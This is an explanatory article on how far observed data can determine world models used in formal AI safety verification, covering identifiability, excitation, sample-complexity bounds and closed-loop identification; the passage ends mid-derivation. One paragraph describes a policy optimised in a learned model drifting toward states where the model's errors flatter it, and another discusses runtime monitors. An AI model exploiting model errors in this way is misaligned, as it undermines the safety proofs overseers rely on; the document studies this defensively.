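# Identifiability limits on learning verifiable world models from data

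## What a safety verifier needs from a world model, and what data can determine

A world model is a mathematical description of how the state of an environment changes, given the actions taken in it. In some AI safety proposals, a computer program proves that an AI system stays within set limits in such a model, and people take the proof as evidence about the real world. If a learning algorithm built the model from observations, the proof is evidence about the environment only to the extent that those observations determine how the environment behaves. Observations often fit more than one model, and identifiability theory studies the conditions under which they fit only one.

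Control engineers studied this problem in system identification before AI safety was a field. Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* defines system identification as the "art and science of building mathematical models of dynamic systems" from observed inputs and outputs. Interest has revived because AI researchers now want learned models that also support proofs. For example, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act while building a symbolic abstraction of it for formal analysis.

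### A room and a heater

Let x(t) be the temperature of a room at hour t, in degrees above the outdoor air, and let u(t) be the power of its heater in kilowatts. A simple world model of the room is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

Here a is the share of its warmth that the room keeps over an hour, b is the number of degrees that one kilowatt adds in an hour, and w(t) is noise, such as draughts and people coming in. The temperature is the state, the heater power is the action, and the equation is the next-state rule. A log of hourly temperatures and powers is a trajectory. The state must contain everything needed to determine how the system evolves, given future inputs and noise. In a house with thick stone walls, the air temperature alone would not be enough, because the heat stored in the stone also affects the next hour's temperature.

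Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 2, there is no noise, the heater can deliver at most 3 kilowatts, and the safety specification requires that the room never be more than 35 degrees warmer than the outdoor air. If the room is at most 30 degrees warmer than the outdoor air, then an hour later the difference is at most 0.8 × 30 + 2 × 3 = 30 degrees. A room that starts within this limit therefore stays within it, and the reachable set, meaning all the states the room can get to, never includes 35. This is a complete safety proof, but whether it applies to a real room depends on the values of a and b.

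### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the same arrangement for AI systems in general. Their framework combines a world model, which describes how the AI system affects the outside world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a formal proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. They point out that without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between a system's inputs and outputs, while most safety concerns are about outcomes.

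In their formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. Returning a set rather than a single distribution allows for ignorance about which one is correct. The model should also cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate them.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

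| Level | World model | Part played by data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the AI system's design | Implicit |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Learned |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against specific human-made models | Learned |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Machine learning may help to produce them |
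| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Starting and boundary conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | None |

Learning from data thus defines levels 1 and 2, may be used at level 3, and is still needed at level 4. In one of their own examples, whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that have to be inferred from observation because nobody can deduce them from physics alone.

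Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be impossible for systems that deal with human users, the economy or ecosystems, in which case the model has to come from machine learning. They concede that many learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in novel situations. They also argue that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. This is part of their reply to the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough. It requires some measure of the uncertainty, which again depends on the data.

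### Identifiability, excitation and error bounds

A model is identifiable if ideal, unlimited data from the stated kind of experiment determine it uniquely. Suppose the room loses heat through its walls and through a window, so that a = 1 − (wall loss) − (window loss). Temperature readings can show that the two losses add up to 0.2 but not how that total is split, because losses of 0.15 and 0.05 produce exactly the same temperatures as losses of 0.19 and 0.01. Bellman and Åström introduced this concept as structural identifiability. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* defines a parameter as structurally identifiable if distinct values of it cannot produce identical outputs. This is a yes-or-no property that assumes perfect measurement. *Employing Observability Rank Conditions for Taking into Account Experimental Information a priori* contrasts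 it with practical identifiability, which concerns the scarce and noisy data available in practice and is quantified, typically with a confidence interval.

A model can be identifiable in principle and still escape a particular recording. Treat the losses as one number again, so that only a and b are unknown, and suppose that the owner leaves the heater at 1 kilowatt and that there is no noise. The room sits at 10 degrees and the log repeats the same line for as long as anyone cares to keep it. All it says is that 10 = 10a + b. The values a = 0.8 and b = 2 satisfy this, but so do 0.5 and 5, or 0.9 and 1. What the log lacks is excitation, which is variation in the inputs or states that makes competing models predict different observations. One hour with the heater off would supply it, since the three models then predict 8, 5 and 9 degrees. (Draughts would help too. A gust that knocks the room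 off its 10 degrees lets an observer see how quickly it returns.)

Even with an identifiable model and a varied experiment, N noisy samples give only an estimate. An error bound is a proven limit on how far that estimate can be from the truth, usually with a stated probability, and the sample complexity is the amount of data needed for a given accuracy and confidence. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), the theory of system identification concentrated until recently on what happens as the number of samples tends to infinity. A verifier has a finite log, so it needs the newer finite-sample results. *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification* (2023) derives a finite-sample bound for linear systems driven by random inputs, in which the error falls roughly as 1/√T, where T is the length of the recording. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes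 about a hundred times the data. Raising the confidence takes much less additional data, because the error grows with the square root of log(1/δ), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.005% widens the bound by a factor of only about 1.8. The error also depends heavily on how strongly the inputs excite the system relative to the noise. The techniques give meaningful bounds only for systems that do not grow exponentially without control, which excludes some of the systems that most need a safety proof.

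These failures have different remedies. A longer recording narrows a wide error bound, but it doesn't solve the other two problems. The log of the constant heater has to be supplemented with a different experiment, and finding the split between walls and window requires another sensor or outside knowledge of the building.

### Fixing the verdict without fixing the model

However, a verifier does not need the true model as long as the safety verdict is the same for all consistent models. A model is consistent if it belongs to the assumed class and fits the recorded data under the noise assumptions.

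The constant heater shows how far this can go. Its log forces b = 10(1 − a), and putting that into the next-state rule gives

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + (1 − a)·10u(t)

If a lies between 0 and 1, the next temperature is a weighted average of the present temperature and ten times the heater power. With at most 3 kilowatts, neither exceeds 30 in a room that starts below 30, so their average cannot either. The 35-degree specification therefore holds in every consistent model, although the log contains no information about a. A different specification could require that a room starting at 10 degrees stay below 16 during one hour at full power. The temperature after that hour is 30 − 20a, which is 14 degrees for a = 0.8 and 20 degrees for a = 0.5, so the same log does not determine whether the room meets this specification.

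Similarly, the split between wall and window losses doesn't matter for the room as it is, but it does if the owner seals the window so that no heat escapes there. At full power, the sealed room will settle at about 32 degrees if the wall loss is 0.19, and at 40, above the 35-degree limit, if it is 0.15. No amount of temperature data from the unsealed room can determine which will happen.

van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023), in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, made this idea into a general theory. They call data informative for a property if every system consistent with the data has it. One of their examples is a linear system with a two-dimensional state and one input. Identifying it takes at least three measured transitions. They record two, which leaves two numbers in the model completely free, and then show that the system is controllable (its inputs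 can steer the state anywhere) whatever those numbers are.

In another example from van Waarde and colleagues, a system with a single state follows x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), and one measured transition shows that b = 1 but leaves a unknown. For each value of a, some controller of the form u = K·x stabilises the system. But a = 1 requires K between −2 and 0, and a = −1 requires K between 0 and 2, so no single controller works for both. A verifier needs one policy that passes in every consistent model, even if each model has a safe policy of its own. In a third example, they find such a controller from two transitions of an unstable system. Two numbers in the model are again undetermined, but they cancel out under that controller, so every consistent model behaves identically. Computational methods can now verify all consistent models at once.

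Data can also show that a system lacks a property. *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases: all systems consistent with the data have the property, only some do, or none does. In one three-dimensional example from the paper, the data already show that the input cannot reach one component of the state. More data could only shrink the set of consistent systems, so no further experiment could show that the system is controllable. When only some consistent systems have the property, more data or valid prior knowledge may settle the question.

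A safety verdict can depend heavily on prior knowledge. The heater verdict assumed that a lies between 0 and 1. Without that assumption, a = 1.2 and b = −2 also fit the log, since 12 − 2 = 10. In that model the room warms up by itself, the heater cools it, and the temperature passes 35 degrees seven hours after somebody turns the heater off. Common sense rules this out for rooms. For less familiar systems, the assumed class of models may be the weakest part of the proof, because the data cannot confirm it. Assumptions about noise matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues study noise that acts only in known directions but can be any size, and find that without structural knowledge such noisy data can never guarantee controllability or stability.

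### How small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much a proof's guarantee weakens when the model is only nearly right. If a policy provably meets its specification over n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most e per step, then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − e)^n. This is because the proof carries over as long as the model is right at every step. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − e, and at each later step with at least the same probability, given that it was right at all earlier steps. Multiplying these probabilities gives the bound.

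For n = 1,000 steps, the guarantee is about 37% if e = 0.001 and about 99% if e = 0.00001. But a controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes and a million in a little over a day. Over a million steps, even e = 0.00001 guarantees less than 0.01%. A 99% guarantee requires e to be about 0.01/n. Multiplying the per-step probabilities also requires e to hold at each step given that the model has been right so far. If e is only an overall error rate for each step, the safe formula is 1 − n·e. For n = 1,000, that still gives 99% when e = 0.00001 but 0% when e = 0.001.

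The formula is pessimistic in counting the guarantee as lost at the first error, even a harmless one. Many errors are small deviations, and whether they shrink or grow depends on the dynamics. In the heated room, a deviation shrinks to 0.8 of its size every hour, so a model that is off by at most d degrees per hour never drifts more than 5d degrees from the truth. A verifier can cover this error by adding a margin of 5d. In a system that multiplies deviations by 1.1 at each step, an initial error of 0.01 grows to about 138 after a hundred steps, which is too large for any useful margin to cover.

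The harder condition is that e must hold for the states and actions of the system under verification. An error rate measured on recorded data is an average over the states and actions in that data. Suppose a model is always wrong in one state and right everywhere else. If that state makes up one step in 100,000 of the data, the measured e is 0.00001. If an AI system's policy enters the state once in every hundred steps, e is 0.01 for that system, and its guarantee over 1,000 steps drops from 99% to about 0.004%. There is reason to expect shifts in this direction, because a policy selected for doing well in the model will tend to favour states where the model's errors make the policy look better.

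Accurate predictions on held-out data are therefore weak evidence of safety by themselves, as Yu (2026) notes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a driving model that has learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions. An engineer cannot infer from that correlation how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse. Conformal methods, which attach error margins with a proven coverage rate to a model's predictions, do not remove this difficulty because they require new cases to resemble the calibration data. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) notes that their guarantees are weakest under the shift that new interventions cause.

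One partial answer is to keep checking the model while the system runs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme similar to the 2024 framework. The programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), includes monitors that test whether new observations agree with the mathematical model of the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues would pair such a monitor with a trustworthy backup controller. The monitor can report a mismatch only after the system has encountered it, so the backup must be able to recover from states where the model has just proved wrong.

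## A linear system driven by chosen inputs

Data determine a model most easily when the system is linear, the experimenter can measure its whole state, and the experimenter chooses the inputs. The heated room is such a system if its owner may set the heater freely. The general form is

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

where x(t) is now a list of n numbers, u(t) is a list of m inputs, and A and B are matrices of fixed coefficients. For the room, n = m = 1, and A and B are the numbers a and b.

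### Least squares

Suppose first that the owner knows a and wants b. Subtracting a·x(t) from the next temperature leaves y(t) = b·u(t) + w(t), so every hour gives one noisy reading of b·u(t). Least squares picks the estimate b̂ that minimises the sum of squared misfits, Σ(y(t) − b̂·u(t))². Setting the derivative with respect to b̂ to zero gives

b̂ = Σ u(t)·y(t) / Σ u(t)²

and putting b·u(t) + w(t) in place of y(t) gives the error

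b̂ − b = Σ u(t)·w(t) / Σ u(t)²

Suppose the owner tosses a coin each hour to set the heater U kilowatts above or below a middle setting. From here on, x and u are departures from the middle. After N hours the denominator is N·U². The numerator has N terms of typical size U·σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Their signs are random, so they mostly cancel and leave a sum of about U·σ·√N. The error in b is therefore about σ/(U·√N). With noise of 1 degree, an input of 1 kilowatt and N = 10,000, the error is about 0.01.

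Ten thousand hours is nearly fourteen months. Doubling the heater's swing would give the same accuracy in a quarter of the time, because the error depends on N·U².

If a is unknown as well, least squares fits both numbers together. The coin tosses are unrelated to the current temperature, so the two estimates hardly interfere: the error in b stays near 0.01, and the error in a is σ divided by √N times the typical swing of the temperature. For a = 0.8 and b = 2 that swing is about 3.7 degrees, which puts the error in a near 0.003. (Inputs that a controller picks from the measured temperature do not separate the estimates in this way.)

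These errors affect the safety proof. Ignoring draughts, a room heated at its full 3 kilowatts settles at 3b/(1 − a) degrees above the outdoor air, which is 30 for the true values. To be cautious, a verifier could assume that each estimate is off by two standard errors in the dangerous direction. The upper bound would then be 45 degrees after 100 hours of coin tosses, well over the 35-degree limit, and about 31 after 10,000 hours. The proof first succeeds at around 600 hours, or 26 days.

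### Persistent excitation and the fundamental lemma

Coin tosses are one way of varying an input. Control engineers have an exact criterion for whether a given input varies enough. Write the input sequence in a row, write the same sequence shifted by one step underneath, and continue until there are L rows. For five inputs and L = 3, the rows are

u(1), u(2), u(3)

u(2), u(3), u(4)

u(3), u(4), u(5)

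This is the Hankel matrix of the input. The input is persistently exciting of order L if the matrix has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. A constant input fails at order 2 because the two rows of its matrix are equal. The single pulse 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 passes at order 3 because the rows of its matrix are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). With m inputs, each row becomes a block of m rows. The recording must then last at least (m + 1)·L − 1 steps, because a matrix with more rows than columns cannot have independent rows.

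In *A note on persistency of excitation*, Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005) proved a theorem about such inputs, now known as the fundamental lemma. It applies to a controllable linear system with n states and constant coefficients, recorded without noise under an input that is persistently exciting of order L + n. If the recording is cut into overlapping windows of length L, the trajectories of length L that the system can produce are exactly the weighted sums of these windows.

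The room has one state, so the pulse's order of 3 is enough for windows of two hours. If the room starts at the outdoor temperature, with a = 0.8 and b = 2, the five recorded temperatures are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1.6. The owner wants to know what happens if the room starts at 10 degrees and the heater runs at 3 kilowatts and then at 1.

| Recorded hours | Heater (kW) | Temperature (degrees) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
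| 2 and 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0, 0 | 2, 1.6 | 5 |
| Weighted sum | 3, 1 | 10, 14 | |

Only these weights produce the required start and heater settings, and the weighted sum gives 14 degrees for the second hour. The equation gives the same answer, 0.8 × 10 + 2 × 3, but the owner did not need to estimate a or b. This also decides the 16-degree specification, which could not be decided from the log of the constant heater. Every window in that log is the same (1 and 1 kilowatt, 10 and 10 degrees), so its weighted sums describe only rooms whose temperature has already settled.

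Willems and colleagues call the order L + n somewhat surprising, since the input has to vary over a longer stretch than the windows. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems’ Fundamental Lemma*, proved conversely that an input has to be persistently exciting to work for every controllable system. An experimenter who knows nothing else about the system therefore cannot rely on a lower order. Even so, a system with ten measured states and one input takes only 23 exact readings, by the count of Willems and colleagues.

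This approach requires exact readings. If the readings contain noise, the windows of a long enough recording span every direction, so their weighted sums include sequences that the system could never produce. An engineer then has to go back to estimates with error bounds.

### What the input cannot reach

An ordinary house may not be controllable. Suppose the heater does not warm the hayloft, whose temperature z, again in degrees above the outdoor air, follows z(t+1) = c·z(t). Dry hay cools down, with c = 0.5, say, while damp hay heats itself, and its c might be 1.1. If the loft starts at the outdoor temperature, z stays at zero whatever c is and whatever the owner does with the heater, so the logs are identical for dry and damp hay. But if a warm afternoon then raises the loft's temperature by one degree, damp hay will be more than 35 degrees above the outdoor air within 38 hours.

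A recording that began with the loft at 5 degrees would have revealed c. So when a system is not controllable, the starting state has to supply the variation that the input cannot. Yu, Talebi and colleagues (2021), in *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control*, replaced the controllability assumption with a weaker condition on the states that the input can reach, the states that do not affect the outputs, and the measured trajectories. *Data-Driven Tests for Controllability* extends the lemma to uncontrollable systems and derives an algebraic test of controllability from the data. A verifier also has to check which parts of the system were at rest throughout a recording, because a varied input does not make the recording complete.

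### When only outputs are measured

In the house with thick stone walls, a thermometer measures the air temperature x but nobody measures the heat s in the stone. Suppose that

x(t+1) = 0.7·x(t) + 0.2·s(t) + 2·u(t)

s(t+1) = 0.1·x(t) + 0.9·s(t)

Now describe the stone by z = 2s instead. The equations become

x(t+1) = 0.7·x(t) + 0.1·z(t) + 2·u(t)

z(t+1) = 0.2·x(t) + 0.9·z(t)

The two models have different coefficients but predict the same air temperatures for every sequence of heater settings. The same holds for any invertible change of coordinates. If the output is y = C·x and T is an invertible matrix, replacing A, B and C by TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. When all the states respond to the inputs and all of them affect the outputs, this is the only ambiguity left with ideal data.

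A specification that the stone must never hold more than 20 units of heat therefore has no fixed meaning in a learned model, since the same physical condition is 20 in one set of coordinates and 40 in the other. A limit on the air temperature gets the same verdict in both. The engineer has to state the unsafe region in measured quantities, or else fix the scale of s with another sensor or a known physical law. (With images the ambiguity is larger, because the change of coordinates no longer has to be linear.)

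The outputs respond to a single input pulse in the same way whatever coordinates describe the state, so estimation methods can target this response. *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification* does so by regressing each output on earlier outputs and inputs, which makes the problem least squares again. Estimation takes more data when states are hidden. According to *Symmetric Linear Dynamical Systems are Learnable from Few Observations* (2025), the known guarantees for partly observed systems require an amount of data that grows as a high power of the system's size. As its title indicates, systems with symmetric dynamics need far less.

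### How much data is enough

Least squares has the same kind of error formula for several states as for one. The error is a noise term multiplied by an excitation term, a split that *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) traces to work by Lai and Wei in the early 1980s. The excitation term depends on the direction in which the recorded states and inputs vary least. If a recording varies widely in nine directions but very little in a tenth, the tenth dominates the bound. No bound holds until the recording reaches a minimum length, called the burn-in time, because the data may not yet have varied in every direction. The burn-in time grows with the number of unknowns.

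Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, worked out the bound for a system with n fully measured states that noise alone drives. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for a long enough recording of a stable system, the error in A is at most a constant times

√( n·log(n/δ) / (N·λ) )

Here λ measures how strongly past noise moves the state in the direction where it moves least. The size of the noise cancels out because larger noise increases both the measurement error and the movement of the state in the same proportion. Random inputs added by the experimenter improve the bound because they move the state without adding measurement error.

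Systems with longer memories are easier to learn, although older analyses had suggested the opposite. For a single state, Simchowitz and colleagues found an error proportional to √((1 − |a|)/N), so for the same N, the error for a room with a = 0.8 is about 4.5 times that for a room with a = 0.99. Close to a = 1 the error falls as 1/N, and above 1 it falls exponentially with the length of the recording, because the growing state soon becomes much larger than the noise. This is of limited help for safety, since the data are best when the state is growing out of control, and few experimenters can allow that. The finding also doesn't hold for every unstable system. Zhou and Tu (2026) point out in *CLT-Optimal Parameter Error Bounds for Linear System Identification* that least squares can fail to converge on the truth when two separate unstable states grow at the same rate, because the two then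 grow in a nearly fixed proportion and the recording hardly distinguishes them.

No method can beat the 1/√N rate for stable systems. Simchowitz and colleagues proved this, up to logarithmic factors, for systems that rotate the state and shrink it uniformly. *Sample Complexity Lower Bounds for Linear System Identification* (2019) gives lower bounds that depend on the particular system, stable or not. *Finite Sample Analyses for Continuous-time Linear Systems* (2025) proves that in continuous time the worst-case error cannot fall faster than one over the square root of the running time, however many readings the experimenter takes. For example, ten thousand temperature readings from a single afternoon are much less informative than the same number spread over a year.

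Zhou and Tu recently showed that the constants in the best earlier bounds can overstate the squared error by a factor as large as the number of state variables. This happens when noise enters the system unevenly or when the state variables have very different scales. Their bounds remove the excess for stable systems and for experiments with many separate trajectories. For a system with 100 state variables, a certificate could then require only a hundredth of the data.

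In *Learning Linear Systems under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yang and Shin (2026) relax the assumption that large shocks are extremely rare. If the noise has a finite p-th moment (the average of its size to the power p) for some p above 2, they guarantee an error that falls roughly as N^(−1/2 + 1/p). With p = 4 the rate is N^(−1/4), so ten times the accuracy would take ten thousand times the data, compared with a hundred times at a rate of N^(−1/2). This matters for verification because safety limits are meant to protect against rare large shocks.

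*High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025) studies how much an experimenter gains by designing the inputs instead of choosing them by coin toss, when the true system is on a known, finite list of candidates. Identifying the true system with error probability δ requires that, for each rival, the expected squared differences between the two systems' predictions, in units of the noise variance, add up to at least 2·log(1/(2.4·δ)), which is about 4.2 for δ = 5%. In the heater example, a = 0.8 and a = 0.9 both fit the constant-heater log, but they predict 8 and 9 degrees after an hour with the heater off. With noise of 1 degree, the owner would need at least five such hours to tell them apart with 5% error.

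In one example, the only unknown is whether a single coefficient is 0.1 or 0.2, and random inputs are already optimal. Adding d inputs that drive known parts of the system makes random excitation less efficient, because it spreads its power over all the inputs and only 1/(d + 1) of that power helps determine the coefficient. Designing the inputs therefore helps when the uncertainty is confined to a small part of a large system. When every coefficient is uncertain, *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification* (2026) derives lower bounds that suggest using a limited power budget to increase variation in the least-excited direction.

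### Systems that take exponentially long

All these bounds contain a term for excitation, which is very small in some systems. For example, in a row of rooms with a heater at one end, each room might pass half of its temperature swings to the next. After ten rooms, the swings are about a thousandth their original size. The error in a coefficient is about σ/(U·√N), so a signal a thousand times weaker requires a million times as much data for the same error. Each additional room multiplies the data required by four.

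Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, proved that no algorithm avoids this. They consider systems with n states that are robustly controllable, meaning that a small change in the coefficients cannot make them uncontrollable. In the worst case, an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ takes at least

4^(n−3)·log(1/δ) / (3·ε²)

samples. Going from 10 to 20 states multiplies this by about a million. If controllability is the only assumption, with no margin, the worst-case requirement is infinite, because a link in the chain can be arbitrarily weak. Exponentially strong inputs would also solve the problem, but real heaters have a maximum power.

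The amount of data needed depends on the controllability index, which is the length of the chain from the inputs to the most distant state. Tsiamis and Pappas show that the data requirement stays polynomial in the number of states as long as this index is small. In their simulations of one such chain, adding an input at every second state, like putting heaters in more rooms, changed the growth of the data requirement from exponential to polynomial.

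A coefficient that the heater can hardly exercise makes little difference to any heating policy, but it is safe to ignore only if nothing else can exercise it. If somebody lights a stove in the second room, the way that room warms the first matters, and the recording contains almost no information about it.

Proutiere (2023) objected in a lecture that worst-case lower bounds of this kind "come from wacky and meaningless examples", and argued for bounds specific to the system at hand. The objection has some merit, since Tsiamis and Pappas leave open whether the n-th order integrator, a textbook chain in which each state accumulates the one before it, is hard to learn. But a system-specific bound depends on the coefficients that the experimenter is trying to find, so an experimenter who has not ruled out a weak link has to plan for one.

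Accurate coefficients may also not be enough for control. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) describes systems that can be easy to identify because noise excites every part of them, but the data needed to find a stabilising controller still grow exponentially with the number of states. Some systems in this class have nearly equal coefficients and trajectories, yet no single controller stabilises them all. A small error bound on A and B therefore does not guarantee that any one policy will pass.

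### Noise at its worst

The 0.01 error for the heater relied on random noise terms cancelling. A more cautious verifier could assume only that the disturbance never exceeds some bound D. Suppose the disturbance is +D whenever the heater is above its middle setting and −D whenever it is below. With inputs of 1 kilowatt, the log is identical to that of a room without disturbances whose b is larger by D. If D = 1, the owner cannot determine b to better than ±1, no matter how long the log is.

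With more coefficients, even this poor accuracy requires very long experiments. *The sample complexity of worst-case identification of FIR linear systems* (Dahleh, Theodosopoulos and Tsitsiklis, 1993) studies systems whose output is a weighted sum of the last M inputs plus a disturbance of at most D, with inputs between −1 and 1. It measures error as the sum of the absolute errors in the M coefficients. Long experiments can guarantee an error of at most 2D, and no experiment can guarantee less than D. The shortest experiment that shrinks the range of consistent models to its minimum width of 2D lasts between 2^(M−1) + M − 1 and 2^M + M − 1 steps. For M = 20 this is at least 524,307 steps, and for M = 30 more than half a billion.

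The proof of the lower bound uses a system with M weights, each of size D/(M − 1), whose signs follow a chosen pattern of pluses and minuses. If the last M inputs are all at full strength and match the pattern, the output is D·M/(M − 1), slightly more than D. If even one sign differs, the output is at most D, and a disturbance can cancel it exactly. An experimenter who has never tried this pattern or its mirror image may therefore record only zeros, and cannot then tell the system from one with all the signs reversed. The patterns form 2^(M−1) mirror-image pairs, and the experiment has to include one pattern from each.

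Dahleh and colleagues proved that accepting a larger error, at any fixed multiple of the minimum width, lowers the exponent but still leaves the required length growing exponentially with M. For twice the minimum width, their formula gives a lower bound of only 24 steps at M = 30, but about 240,000 at M = 100. If the noise is instead random with a standard deviation of 1, 10,000 coin-toss inputs determine each of 30 weights to within about 0.01, and the thirty errors add up to about 0.24.

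Noise that is both random and bounded falls between these extremes. If it sometimes comes close to its bound, the readings where it does each rule out a range of models, and the set of models consistent with the data can shrink faster than the least-squares error. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) reports a data requirement proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, for systems in which inputs and states multiply each other, compared with 1/ε² for least squares. This faster rate depends on having the right bound. If the noise can exceed the assumed bound, the method may discard the true model.

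The recording is little help in choosing between these assumptions. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with the inputs by construction, so they don't show a disturbance that follows the heater. Choosing the inputs by coin toss protects against disturbances that don't depend on the heater, since they can correlate with the coin only by chance, but not against an occupant who opens a window whenever the heater comes on. The estimate of b then describes the room together with the occupant, and a safety proof based on it may fail when the occupant is away.

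## A system recorded while its controller is running

Few recordings come from experiments with freely chosen inputs. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) gives three reasons why engineers record systems in closed loop, with a controller choosing the inputs based on the system's measured behaviour. The system may be unstable without its controller, or the feedback may be so much a part of the system that switching it off would do damage. Most often, the data come from normal operation, as in production plants, heating systems and water treatment. Even a long and varied recording of this kind may not determine the system's dynamics.

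Consider a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off more heat the warmer it gets. Let x(t) be its temperature at minute t, in degrees above the intended one, and let u(t) be the setting of a jacket that heats the vessel when u is positive and cools it when u is negative. Suppose that the vessel follows the same equation as the heated room, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t), but with a = 1.2, b = 1 and noise of about 1 degree. Without control, a deviation grows by 20% a minute. A controller prevents this by setting u(t) = −0.7·x(t), which gives

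x(t+1) = (a − 0.7b)·x(t) + w(t) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t)

A long log determines the 0.5 accurately but gives no other information about a and b, because the jacket setting is always the same multiple of the temperature. Every pair with a − 0.7b = 0.5 fits the log equally well, including a = 0.85 and b = 0.5. If an operator switches the controller off, a 1-degree deviation in the true vessel grows to about 6 degrees after ten minutes and 38 after twenty, whereas the model with a = 0.85 predicts that it shrinks to 0.2 and then 0.04.

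Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, use an example of this kind and point out that knowing the controller's gain (here −0.7) does not help. If the gain is also unknown, even less may be identifiable. In an example from *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025), one can estimate how fast the process responds from closed-loop data, but cannot separate the strength of its response from the controller's gain.

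Some methods give a wrong answer instead of an ambiguous one. A plot of the vessel's temperature against the jacket setting is a perfect straight line, with the temperature 1.4 degrees lower for each extra unit of heating, as if heating cooled the vessel. The line comes from the controller's rule, which adds one unit of heating for each 1.4 degrees the temperature falls. Gustavsson and colleagues show that correlation and spectral methods make this error, returning the inverse of the feedback, if they do not build in the order of cause and effect.

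A verifier can use the log to prove the recorded controller safe without knowing a or b, because all models consistent with the log behave identically under that controller. But if somebody changes the gain to −0.7 + k, each minute multiplies a deviation by 0.5 + k·b, and the log does not constrain b. Suppose the operator knows from the jacket's design that b lies between 0 and 2. Then deviations die out in every consistent model for gains between −1.45 and −0.45, and a verifier can approve that range. To approve gains outside it, the verifier would need tighter bounds on b.

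### Making the log informative

The most direct remedy is to add a test signal to the controller's output. Let u(t) = −0.7·x(t) + v(t), where a coin toss sets v(t) to +s or −s. Then

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + b·v(t) + w(t)

and the coin tosses expose b, after which a = 0.5 + 0.7b follows. By the least-squares error formula, the error in b is about 1/(s·√N) after N minutes. With s = 1, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 minutes, or a week. With s = 0.1 it takes a million minutes, nearly two years. The model is identifiable in both cases, but a factory may not be willing to wait for the second. Merely ruling out the rival model, at two standard errors, takes about 16 readings with s = 1 and 1,600 with s = 0.1. The advantage of the weaker signal is that it hardly disturbs the vessel: it widens the normal temperature swings by half a percent, compared with 41% for s = 1.

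An operator who doesn't want to add noise can switch between controllers. Running the vessel with a gain of −0.4 determines a − 0.4b = 0.8. Subtracting the first equation, a − 0.7b = 0.5, leaves 0.3b = 0.3, so b = 1 and a = 1.2. A nonlinear controller that uses one gain for small deviations and another for large ones also determines a and b, without switching.

Gustavsson and colleagues give a general condition for linear systems with a delay somewhere in the loop. If the experimenter adds as many independent test signals as the system has inputs, the data identify the system under any linear feedback. Without test signals, the experimenter needs at least 1 + (number of inputs)/(number of outputs) different, suitably chosen linear controllers. Two are enough for the vessel, while a plant with six inputs and two outputs needs four. When the condition holds, the experimenter can analyze the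 data as if there were no feedback.

Sometimes noise alone is enough. Suppose the model predicts the next output from the last n_a outputs and n_b inputs, and the controller looks back n_x steps in the outputs and n_y steps in its own settings. Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković, in *Informative data*, state that for a common class of linear models the noise makes the data informative exactly when n_x ≥ n_a or n_y ≥ n_b. The vessel's model has n_a = n_b = 1, and its controller uses only the current temperature, so it falls short by one. Gevers and colleagues proved that the set point, the temperature at which the controller aims, then has to make up exactly this shortfall. A constant offset counts as one and a sine wave as two. For the vessel, it is therefore enough to raise the set point by 1 degree and leave it there. The average temperature rises by 1.4 degrees if b = 1 and by 0.7 if b = 0.5.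 (This assumes that no other constant source of heat has gone unnoticed.)

A controller with a longer memory would also do. With u(t) = −0.5·x(t) − 0.2·x(t−1), the closed loop becomes

x(t+1) = (a − 0.5b)·x(t) − 0.2b·x(t−1) + w(t)

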